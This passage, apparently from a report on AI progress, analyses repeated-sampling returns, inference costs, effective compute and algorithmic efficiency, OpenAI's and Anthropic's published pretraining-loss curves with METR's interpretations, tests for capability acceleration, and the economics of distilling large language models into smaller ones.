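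After reinforcement learning, about 13% of the model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. On one programming problem, the original model always compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used a faster search. On a planning test, training raised the success rate from 4% to 10% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that a strategy was new to the model, but making a very rare success common may be nearly as useful as adding a new strategy.

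If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at 1%, ten attempts give a chance of about 10% and a hundred give about 63%. For a single hard problem, the return starts almost linear. Over a whole test, the return becomes logarithmic because problems differ so much in difficulty. If as many problems have a success rate between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, each tenfold increase in attempts solves about the same number of additional problems.

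Repeated attempts help only if there is a way to pick out the right answer. On the 2024 AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt at each problem. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised the score to 83%, and using a trained scoring program to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. On GPQA Diamond, taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score only from 77.3% to 78.0%, presumably because the model tended to repeat its mistakes.

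OpenAI also entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. With 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points by using tests to help choose which of its attempts to submit. Choosing at random would have scored 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal, but in that case the contest's own scoring identified the good programs, and few real tasks provide such scoring.

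Blind repetition yields even less when answers vary in quality instead of being right or wrong. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 10 attempts is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2. The gain grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of attempts. Returns are better if a few attempts are far better than the rest, as may happen with research ideas, but someone still has to recognise the good ones.

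### When reasoning beats the logarithm

Blind search has logarithmic returns because each added choice multiplies the number of possibilities. A lock with ten digits on each dial has 100 combinations if it has two dials, 1,000 if it has three, and ten billion if it has ten. Someone who tries combinations at random needs ten times as many attempts for each extra dial. But if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, ten dials take at most 100 attempts and twenty take at most 200. The number of dials someone can solve is then proportional to the number of attempts.

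Reasoning can have the same advantage when a problem splits into parts that the model can check separately. Reusing the results of those parts helps even more. Suppose a calculation has 30 stages, and each stage uses the result of the previous one twice. Recomputing each result whenever it is needed takes about a billion steps, while writing it down and reusing it takes about 30. A model can reuse results within a single chain of reasoning, because it can read what it has already worked out, but not across separate attempts, because each starts from nothing.

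Many problems are harder to split into parts. The model has to find a useful way to divide the problem, which may take a blind search, and it needs some sign that it has solved each part correctly. If it reuses a part that contains an unnoticed mistake, everything built on that part will be wrong too. Splitting should therefore help most in programming and formal mathematics, where a computer can check the parts.

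The straight lines on OpenAI's charts do not rule out such returns. If a test has equal numbers of problems that need 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens of reasoning, each tenfold increase in tokens lets the model solve another third of the test. The score then rises logarithmically, even if a problem twice as large takes only twice as many tokens. Test scores alone therefore don't show whether a model reasons inefficiently or reasons efficiently about problems of very different sizes.

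### Larger tasks or more expensive ones

Reinforcement learning raises inference bills partly because it teaches models to use longer chains of reasoning. Ord estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make good use of chains about 30 times as long as those of the model it was probably built on. A company pays for training once and can spread that expense over all its users, but someone has to pay for the extra tokens in every answer, which may make the larger bills harder to sustain.

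Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* replies that inference bills may rise because models are doing larger tasks. A person also charges about twice as much for a task that takes twice as long. Suppose a model spends $5 on a one-hour job that would cost $50 in wages, and its successor spends $50 on a ten-hour job that would cost $500. The inference bill has grown tenfold but is still a tenth of the human cost. This kind of progress can continue without making AI less competitive. If the successor instead spent $50 on a job worth $60 in wages, its cost could rise only a little further relative to wages before a person became cheaper.

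Redwood Research expects each model to have roughly linear returns up to some length of task and much worse returns beyond it. In its example for tasks that are easy to check, doubling the length beyond that point takes eight times the compute. Better models would extend the linear range. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 came from extending it, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably depended on spending much more relative to human cost. The distinction is useful, but the essay illustrates it with invented data and doesn't measure how much progress falls on either side. One reader suggested testing whether inference costs on METR's tasks have been doubling faster than time horizons.

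Epoch AI adds that the price of a given ability falls quickly after a model first reaches it. To get about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December, but its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell by only a factor of about three in eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that prices generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. At that rate, the thousandfold cost gap between o3 and a person on ARC-AGI puzzles would close in three to four and a half years.

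Shorter reasoning accounts for part of the fall in price. Meta penalised Muse Spark for long thinking during reinforcement learning. On AIME, the model first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved again as its answers lengthened. More reinforcement learning can therefore make an answer cheaper or more expensive. Epoch AI warns that the price trend may exaggerate the savings on real work, because it is based on benchmarks, where small models trained to imitate large ones do unusually well.

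## Why progress over time can outrun the scaling curve

A scaling law describes how performance changes when a developer adds compute without changing the method, but developers often change their methods. To compare models built with different methods, researchers use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data since a reference date. If a model trained with 10²⁵ operations performs as well as the previous year's methods would have with 3 × 10²⁵, its effective compute relative to that year is 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

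Training compute is in turn the money spent on a training run multiplied by the number of operations a dollar buys, so

effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency.

When each factor grows moderately, their product grows fast. The table shows an invented but realistic case in which a test score rises by 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in effective compute. Epoch AI found the same slope for training compute on GPQA Diamond.

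| Factor | Growth per year | Points added per year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the training run | 2.5 times | 4.8 |
| Operations per dollar | 1.33 times | 1.5 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 times | 5.7 |
| Effective compute | 10 times | 12 |

After three years, effective compute has grown 1,000-fold and the score has risen from, say, 30% to 66%, while the developer's bill has grown only about 16-fold. The curve is still just as flat, with each 12 points taking a tenfold increase in effective compute, but more than half of every tenfold increase comes from better chips and methods. If the developer froze its budget, the score would still rise by about 7 points a year.

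That last figure is probably too high, because the three factors are not independent. People find better algorithms by running experiments, which need compute, and some algorithms only help in large training runs.

### How fast algorithms have improved

The standard historical estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues collected more than 200 measurements of how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard collections of text. They added time to a scaling law and found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (95% range: 5 to 14 months), so efficiency grew about 2.8 times a year (1.8 to 5.3). Growth in compute still contributed more than these efficiency gains to the improvement over the period.

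A steady rate like this suggests a stream of inventions that each save some compute at any size of model. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Thompson and colleagues at MIT looked for those inventions. They tested some well-known improvements by removing them from small models and took estimates for others from other papers. Together these improvements explained less than a 100-fold gain in efficiency, while earlier work implied a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

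Most of the missing gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which today's language models use. The transformer's loss falls with a steeper exponent, so its advantage is small in small experiments but becomes very large as computing power increases. Extrapolating this advantage to large training runs brought the total gain to about 7,000 times. Ord's remark that better algorithms lower the constant in the scaling law without changing its shape therefore fits most of the other inventions tested, but not the transformer.

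If gains depend on scale in this way, a slowdown in compute growth would also slow algorithmic progress. The size of the resulting error in the estimates depends on how often a company measures its progress. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations one year and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ the next. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3 times. With the old budget of 10²⁵ operations, the new methods might have produced a model that the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match, a gain of only 2.5 times. The overstatement is modest for a single year, but over a decade in which compute grows many thousandfold, it can account for most of the measured progress.

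### Compute and method in 809 models

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tried to separate the two causes using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It measured performance as the odds of a right answer on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, and estimated how much those odds depend on a model's training compute, release date and developer. It attributed the remaining variation to the individual model.

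Ten times the compute multiplied the odds by about 2.2. Thanks to methods shared across the industry, models from the end of the period needed 7.5 times less compute to match earlier ones. The two groups of releases are about 20 months apart on average, so the compute needed fell by a factor of a little over three per year. This is close to the estimate by Ho's team, which used a different test and different models. On MATH Level 5, the shared methods reduced the compute needed by a factor of 11. Algorithmic efficiency thus has no single value, because a better method can help more with one kind of problem than with another.

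Compute had a much larger effect on the best models. The highest-scoring model was Meta's Llama 2 70B at the start of the period and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at the end. Mertens and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much training compute. By their slope, that increase multiplies the odds by about 19, while the shared gain in efficiency only doubles them. They attribute 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute.

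The factor of 5,000 looks too high. Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8 × 10²³ operations. At 5,000 times that, GPT-4.5 would have used about 4 × 10²⁷, or 200 times as much as GPT-4, which is twice OpenAI's usual increase for a full generation. An overestimate would also help explain why GPT-4.5 appears unusually inefficient for an OpenAI model in this analysis. The main conclusion would probably still hold after a correction, since even a 300-fold increase would multiply the odds by about seven. The analysis may also attribute to compute some gains that came from better algorithms. It assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, so if an algorithm works best in large runs, the analysis counts part of its benefit as a benefit of scale.

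Among all 809 models, differences in compute explain only 32% of the variation in scores. Developers differ widely in efficiency, and so do models from the same developer. After adjusting for release date, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th. Efficiency matters most for small models. The compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro (after a correction for guessing) fell about 50-fold over the period among the major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included.

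These figures all measure compute as parameters times training tokens, which leaves out reinforcement learning and long reasoning. The omission made little difference for most models released before the end of 2024, but it matters a great deal for GPT-5, which OpenAI released five months after the data end.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI had usually increased training compute about 100-fold with each full generation of GPT. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor. GPT-5 still outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including programming and search.

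The way OpenAI divided its compute explains this. Until late 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything that came after. New techniques for training models to reason improved performance so much that, by Epoch AI's rough estimate, a developer could cut pretraining tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch's illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training now needs $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of later training.

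OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5 and got something better than either model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Reinforcement learning needs a lot of testing, which is slower and more expensive on a large model, and people have to design suitable problems for it. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were better than OpenAI's at programming.

GPT-5 is good evidence that a model can improve while its training compute falls, but weaker evidence that progress now requires less compute overall, because the comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total. Some of a model's apparent algorithmic efficiency comes from compute the developer used for earlier experiments.

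GPT-5 was an extreme case of a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, even though the compute used in the largest training runs was growing fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times as much as GPT-4 but did not clearly beat its competitors. The pattern seems to have continued. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from December 2026, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far less. More than three years earlier, GPT-4 had used about 2 × 10²⁵.

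Epoch AI expected this period to end soon. By one estimate, compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every four months, which could not continue once that training made up a large share of total training compute. GPT-6 would then probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published compute totals for these models, but its record of pretraining loss suggests that it did return to improving its base models, the models that pretraining produces.

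### The bend in OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's base models, from GPT-3.5 (about 0.99) and GPT-4 (about 0.91) to recent ones below 0.8. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) plotted the 13 models by release date and fitted two straight lines. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Other fits put the acceleration at four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

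Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to emerge at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. The model that did the mathematics had a loss of 0.76. Lowering the loss from there to 0.68 to 0.70 would take five or six months if the newer rate of progress lasts, and about three years at the older rate.

Under a standard scaling law, progress would slow rather than accelerate. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the part of the loss above the irreducible floor shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the loss falls by a smaller amount each year. The table assumes a floor of 0.60, compute that grows fourfold a year, and the exponent of 0.178 from the corrected Chinchilla fit.

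| Years of steady growth | Loss | Fall during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | |
| 1 | 0.905 | 0.085 |
| 2 | 0.838 | 0.067 |
| 3 | 0.786 | 0.052 |
| 4 | 0.745 | 0.041 |

OpenAI's loss reached a similar level after about four years, but by a very different path. Most of the drop before 2026 came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the curve was nearly flat after that. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, despite being released almost three years apart. The old rate of 0.022 a year therefore averages one large drop and a long plateau, and the new rate looks so fast partly because of that plateau.

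Under the table's assumptions, going from 0.99 to 0.90 takes about 4 times the effective compute, and going from 0.90 to 0.76 takes another 34 times. Together, the two steps take about 150 times over four years, or 3.5 times a year, which is not unusually fast. The total depends heavily on the floor, which nobody knows. A floor of 0.50 gives 35 times and a floor of 0.70 gives about 7,000, but even 7,000 is only a little over 9 times a year, slightly less than in the worked example at the start of this section. OpenAI's series is therefore compatible with an ordinary rate of progress that reached OpenAI's base models late and all at once.

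### Catching up after two years

OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of the company's most recent models. A later section covers how much AI speeds up its own development.

In *gw's Shortform*, forum user gw (2026) gives a more detailed version, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, as was widely known. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The bend comes at almost exactly that time. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated improvements, and then used the computing capacity built up in the meantime for several larger runs in quick succession.

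The catching-up explanation fits the dates and requires nothing new, so it is a sensible default. If it is right, the loss should fall more slowly once the backlog of ideas and spare chips runs out, in line with the scaling law. A rate of 0.156 a year that continued well into 2027 would be hard to explain as catching up.

Anthropic's figures give some support to this reading. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He was responding to Pachocki's proposal that developers use loss to agree on limits to the pace of development. METR added the data to its analysis and found, Techkoll reports, that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks part of the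 difference may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. A company that had never stopped improving its base models would have had less to catch up on. However, the two companies measure loss on different text, so their curves are not directly comparable.

### Whether the bend is an artefact

Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may come from how the company measured it. The test text is OpenAI's own code, and developers have trained recent models on more code than older ones. Training a model on more code and less prose would lower its loss on this test without making it better overall.

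In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov took 19 reasoning models that anyone can download and measured the loss of their base models on code, web pages and a mixture of other text, all published after the models' training data ended. The three measures correlated strongly, and Ivanov concludes that the choice of text matters little. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the models ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and models that differ so much in size will fall in a similar order on almost any text. OpenAI's curve depends on much smaller differences, of a few hundredths in loss.

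A second concern is how the software splits text into tokens. OpenAI switched from the scheme used for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to one with a larger vocabulary for GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a worry that the published figures do not correct for this. The change came in 2024, so it cannot have caused a bend in 2026, but it could have exaggerated one. Longer tokens contain more text and are harder to predict, which raises the loss per token. If the new scheme's tokens were 2% longer on OpenAI's code, the loss would rise by about 0.018, enough to hide most of a year's progress at the old rate. The change might then explain some of the plateau after GPT-4, but not the steep fall that followed the plateau.

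With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft ran its MAI-2 base model on the same code, using the same tokens, and got a loss of 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, says this is about the same as the loss of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes a pure artefact less likely, because an outside model should have done worse if OpenAI's recent models scored well only because they had become familiar with the company's own code. But a general shift towards code in everyone's training data would still explain both results, so Ord's objection stands until OpenAI publishes the same curve for ordinary prose.

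### Better models with the same loss

If the base models improved so abruptly, we would expect a similar jump in what the finished models can do. But Techkoll reports no break at the corresponding time in either the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one scale, or METR's own index.

Progress over time can outrun the scaling curve partly because pretraining loss, as Kaplan notes, does not depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan's published figures, as IT之家 reports them, show how much this can matter. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

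| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose by 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, while the loss hardly changed. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of OpenAI's models, although o3 is clearly more capable.

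Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 gives a rough idea of what pretraining contributes, since neither is a reasoning model. From the first to the second, loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. At that rate, a fall in loss of 0.156 a year should add more than 50 points a year. Epoch AI estimates that the best models gain 16.6 points a year. One pair of models is weak evidence for how loss converts into points, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

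METR offered an explanation on 5 December, in a research note by Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich. According to Techkoll, models also differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens, and improving at this can raise test scores while the base model's loss barely changes. The balance between these two sources of improvement has varied among OpenAI's models over time, and both indices let a model use as many output tokens as are useful. A steady rise in the index could therefore conceal two different periods: in 2024 and 2025 the models mostly learned to make better use of long reasoning, and in 2026 the base models improved while the gains from reasoning slowed.

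METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a type of note that receives less review than its reports. In principle, it is easy to test with a capability index that allows every model the same small number of output tokens. If the hypothesis is right, that index should be nearly flat before 2026 and bend upwards afterwards.

Ivanov found that among open models with the same loss, newer ones scored higher, by 6.9 ECI points for each year between their release dates. The best open reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of their progress (95% range 35% to 75%) came without any fall in loss. The share may be different for OpenAI and Anthropic, and it was surely much higher for OpenAI between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

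### Tests for acceleration

Capability indices do show an acceleration, but an earlier one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of progress. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a fixed date. To avoid favoring curves that only fit past data, the study fitted each one to the early data, checked its predictions for the following months, then added another data point and repeated the test.

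Progress had sped up on three of the four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics tests. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, gave the best predictions. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the test is much better evidence that progress sped up than it is for any particular rate of growth since.

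Progress did not accelerate on the fourth measure, which is based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual programming problems. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, and developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. The measure also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in slope hard to detect. The three measures on which progress did accelerate consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI therefore warns that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on other kinds of work.

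The date of the change also depends on the company. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer, separates the ECI by developer. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and because OpenAI then had the best models, the whole frontier seemed to accelerate. Anthropic's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but not until late 2025. Each company sped up only once, so the frontier did not become four times as fast.

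Many observers have attributed Anthropic's later acceleration to coding agents that help with AI research. Nobody had offered that explanation for OpenAI's earlier acceleration, when agents were still too weak. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have scaled up reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. In that case, its faster progress would come from a new and productive use of compute, as GPT-5's did, and the next acceleration would depend on finding another.

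## What distilling a large model into a smaller one achieves

The most capable models are often large and write long answers, which makes them expensive to run. Distillation lowers that cost by training a small student model to imitate the outputs of a larger teacher.

### From teacher to student

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), building on earlier work by Rich Caruana. They observed that the probabilities a trained model assigns to wrong answers contain information. For example, an image classifier may assign only a tiny probability to a picture of a BMW being a garbage truck, but that is still many times the probability it assigns to the picture being a carrot. A smaller model trained only on the label "BMW" doesn't get this information from the label.

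In a language model, the teacher and the student both predict each token of the same text. Training then adjusts the student to minimise

(1 − α) × (loss on the actual next token) + α × (mismatch with the teacher).

The mismatch is the average of log(teacher's probability / student's probability) over all possible tokens, weighted by the teacher's probabilities. It is zero when the two models agree completely. α sets how much the student follows the teacher instead of the text. Hinton's team divided both models' raw scores by a "temperature" before converting them to probabilities, which makes small probabilities large enough to affect training.

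The student learns more per example from the teacher's probabilities than from raw text, because the text shows only one continuation. Suppose a sentence reads "She poured the tea into a cup". Ordinary training shows the student that "cup" came next, while a teacher might give 60% to "cup" and 20% to "mug". The student would need roughly 400 similar sentences to learn that 20% from raw text to within about two percentage points.

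In a 2015 experiment, a small network made 146 errors on a test of handwritten digits after ordinary training, but only 74 when it also learned from a large network, which itself made 67 errors. A distilled network trained without any 3s still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after the researchers corrected its bias against that answer.

A developer without access to the teacher's probabilities can train the student on the teacher's written answers. The steps in these answers give the student more information than the final answers alone. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a model with 3 billion parameters scored 3% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K after training on questions and final answers. Training on worked solutions by commercial frontier models instead raised its score to between 52% and 55%. On the harder MATH problems, the same change raised the score only from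 11% to between 12% and 16%.

### When distillation beats ordinary training

A student can learn faster from a teacher and still be a poor use of compute, because the teacher costs something too. With the approximations used for the scaling laws, the total number of operations is

6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T,

where N_S and N_T are the parameters of the student and the teacher, and D_S and D_T are the tokens they train on. The first term is the student's training, the second is running the teacher over the student's text, and the third is the teacher's own training. If the teacher is three times as large as the student, the second term equals the first, so even a teacher that already exists doubles the bill.

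Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured when distillation is worthwhile, using models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Their law predicts the student's loss from its size, the amount of text it is trained on and the teacher's loss. If a developer has to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training always gives a better model for the same total compute. If the teacher already exists or will serve other purposes, distillation gives the better model up to a certain amount of compute, which rises with the size of the student, and beyond that ordinary training catches up. With enough text, a small model can learn everything its size allows without a teacher, so distillation gets it to its limit sooner but does not raise the limit.

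A later experiment suggests that building a teacher specifically for distillation brings little benefit. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens under 24 different teachers. The best teachers raised its average accuracy on 15 tests by 4.3% of its original value, while ordinary training on 80 billion tokens raised it by about 4.5%. One of those best teachers was the same size as the student and had trained on 300 billion tokens, so anyone who had it could have used it instead of the student.

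A teacher can also be too strong for its student. Busbridge and colleagues found that improving the teacher helps the student at first, then stops helping, and eventually makes the student worse. They explain this with a simple mathematical model in which a large teacher uses part of its limited capacity on patterns the student cannot represent, leaving less for patterns the student could have learned. Lu and Liu saw the same reversal. Their 8-billion-parameter teacher improved the student's accuracy by 4.3% after training on 30 billion tokens, but by only 2.8% after training on 300 billion.

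The two studies disagree about whether only the teacher's loss matters. In both, the teacher's loss predicted the student's loss on familiar kinds of text, but in Lu and Liu's experiments some smaller teachers with a higher loss gave larger gains on unfamiliar text. This makes it hard to pick a teacher by its own performance, and *In Good GRACEs* (2025) proposes a score for how well a teacher's answers suit a particular student.

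A higher-scoring teacher does not always produce a better student in on-policy distillation either. In this method, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores each token, so the student gets feedback on its own mistakes. Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters this way. It averaged 43% on six mathematics tests when trained with a teacher that scored 74%, but 51% with a teacher from another company that scored 70%.

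### How much ability a small student keeps

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) has one of the clearest comparisons. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained several smaller models on 800,000 examples written with its reasoning model R1. The table shows the share of problems each model solved in one attempt. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
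|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 1.5 billion | 29% | 34% | 17% |
| Student | 7 billion | 56% | 49% | 38% |
| Student | 14 billion | 70% | 59% | 53% |
| Student | 32 billion | 73% | 62% | 57% |
| R1, the teacher | 671 billion | 80% | 72% | 66% |

The largest student in the table scores about nine-tenths as high as the teacher with a twentieth of the parameters. It reduces computation by a much smaller factor, because R1 uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for any one token. DeepSeek also tried large-scale reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model without a teacher, and that model reached only 47% on AIME. At that size, distillation worked much better than reinforcement learning alone.

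The smallest student scores 84% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with the teacher's 97%, but it barely beats guessing on GPQA Diamond. One likely reason is that GPQA Diamond requires scientific knowledge. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, argues that reasoning can be packed into fewer and fewer parameters but obscure facts cannot, since a model has to store each one. Models store an estimated 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a student with 7 billion parameters has about 1% of R1's capacity. On a test of 1,400 facts, Li found that scores rose with the logarithm of model size, and that newer open models scored no higher than older ones of the same size. A student that can search the web may not need to store many facts, but without search it will have gaps in its knowledge that mathematics tests don't reveal.

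Other measurements vary widely. The losses in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) imply that distillation closed 17% of the gap between a small model and its teacher in one model family, 81% in another and 88% in a third. *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) reports that on a narrow task, predicting which sentences of a document readers pay attention to, a student with 8 billion parameters kept 90% of the advantage of five frontier models combined, while one with 150 million kept 63%. No single percentage applies generally, and a high one on a narrow task is weak evidence of how well distillation preserves a model's other abilities.

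### The falling size and price of a fixed ability

Small models have improved quickly. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its test scores, divided by the number the model itself has. Among 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. The published version covers 51 models and gives 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls to about one-eleventh in a year.

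Distillation does not seem to be the main cause. Xiao's team credits the trend largely to more and better training text. Of the five compressed models they examined, only one was denser than its original. The others lost more ability than their smaller size would explain, perhaps because their developers did not train them for long enough. Part of the fall in size comes from using more compute for training. The largest Llama 1 model had 65 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion, which took about a third more compute.

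Estimates of how fast prices have fallen depend on whether they measure the price per token or per test run. Epoch AI found that the price per token for a fixed level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, and 40-fold a year for matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions. Newer models often use more tokens per answer, so Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) priced whole test runs in *The Price of Progress*. They found that the price fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. After removing the effects of cheaper chips and stronger competition, they attribute about a threefold fall per year to better algorithms, including distillation.

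They do not estimate distillation's share of that threefold gain. Even if distillation accounted for the whole gain, it would explain only half to two-thirds of the fall in price, measured on a logarithmic scale. Its true share must be lower, because the gain also includes the effects of better data and of models that use only some of their parameters at a time. That share may have grown since Xiao's study, which excluded models trained to reason. DeepSeek's results suggest that distillation helps those models most.

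### Ten times the compute, round after round

Suppose a developer trains a teacher, distils it into a smaller student, then trains a new teacher with ten times the compute and repeats the process. In the table, each tenfold increase in compute raises the teacher's score by 12 points, as on GPQA Diamond, and makes the teacher 3.2 times larger, in line with the Chinchilla rule. Each student has a tenth of its teacher's parameters and scores 8 points lower, roughly the same drop as for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student. Distilling costs 5% as much as training the teacher, and chip prices stay constant. The last two columns give the cost of running each model for a million tokens.

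| Round | Training the teacher | Distilling | Teacher's score | Student's score | Running the teacher | Running the student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $5 million | 50% | 42% | $10 | $1 |
| 2 | $1 billion | $50 million | 62% | 54% | $32 | $3.20 |
| 3 | $10 billion | $500 million | 74% | 66% | $100 | $10 |

To users, this looks like rapid progress. Each new student beats the previous teacher at about a third of the price, and the third student costs as much to run as the first teacher but scores 16 points higher. The developer, however, still pays ten times as much for each 12-point gain as for the one before. The teachers would have cost and scored the same without distillation. Distillation makes each improvement cheaper to use, but it does not make the next one larger or cheaper to achieve, so repeating it does not make progress compound.

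The savings could in principle pay for the next teacher. In round 1, the student saves $9 per million tokens, so the developer would have to serve 100 trillion tokens to save the extra $900 million that the second teacher costs. Saving the extra $9 billion for the third teacher would take more than 300 trillion tokens. Usage would have to triple every round. Lower prices encourage usage, but distillation doesn't guarantee that much growth. In practice, total bills have kept rising. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

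Making the student model larger also brings diminishing returns. *Rec-Distill* (2026) found that distillation improved performance at every student size, but performance rose with size at nearly the same rate as without distillation. The study covers recommendation systems, so it is only indirect evidence about language models.

### Students that beat their teachers

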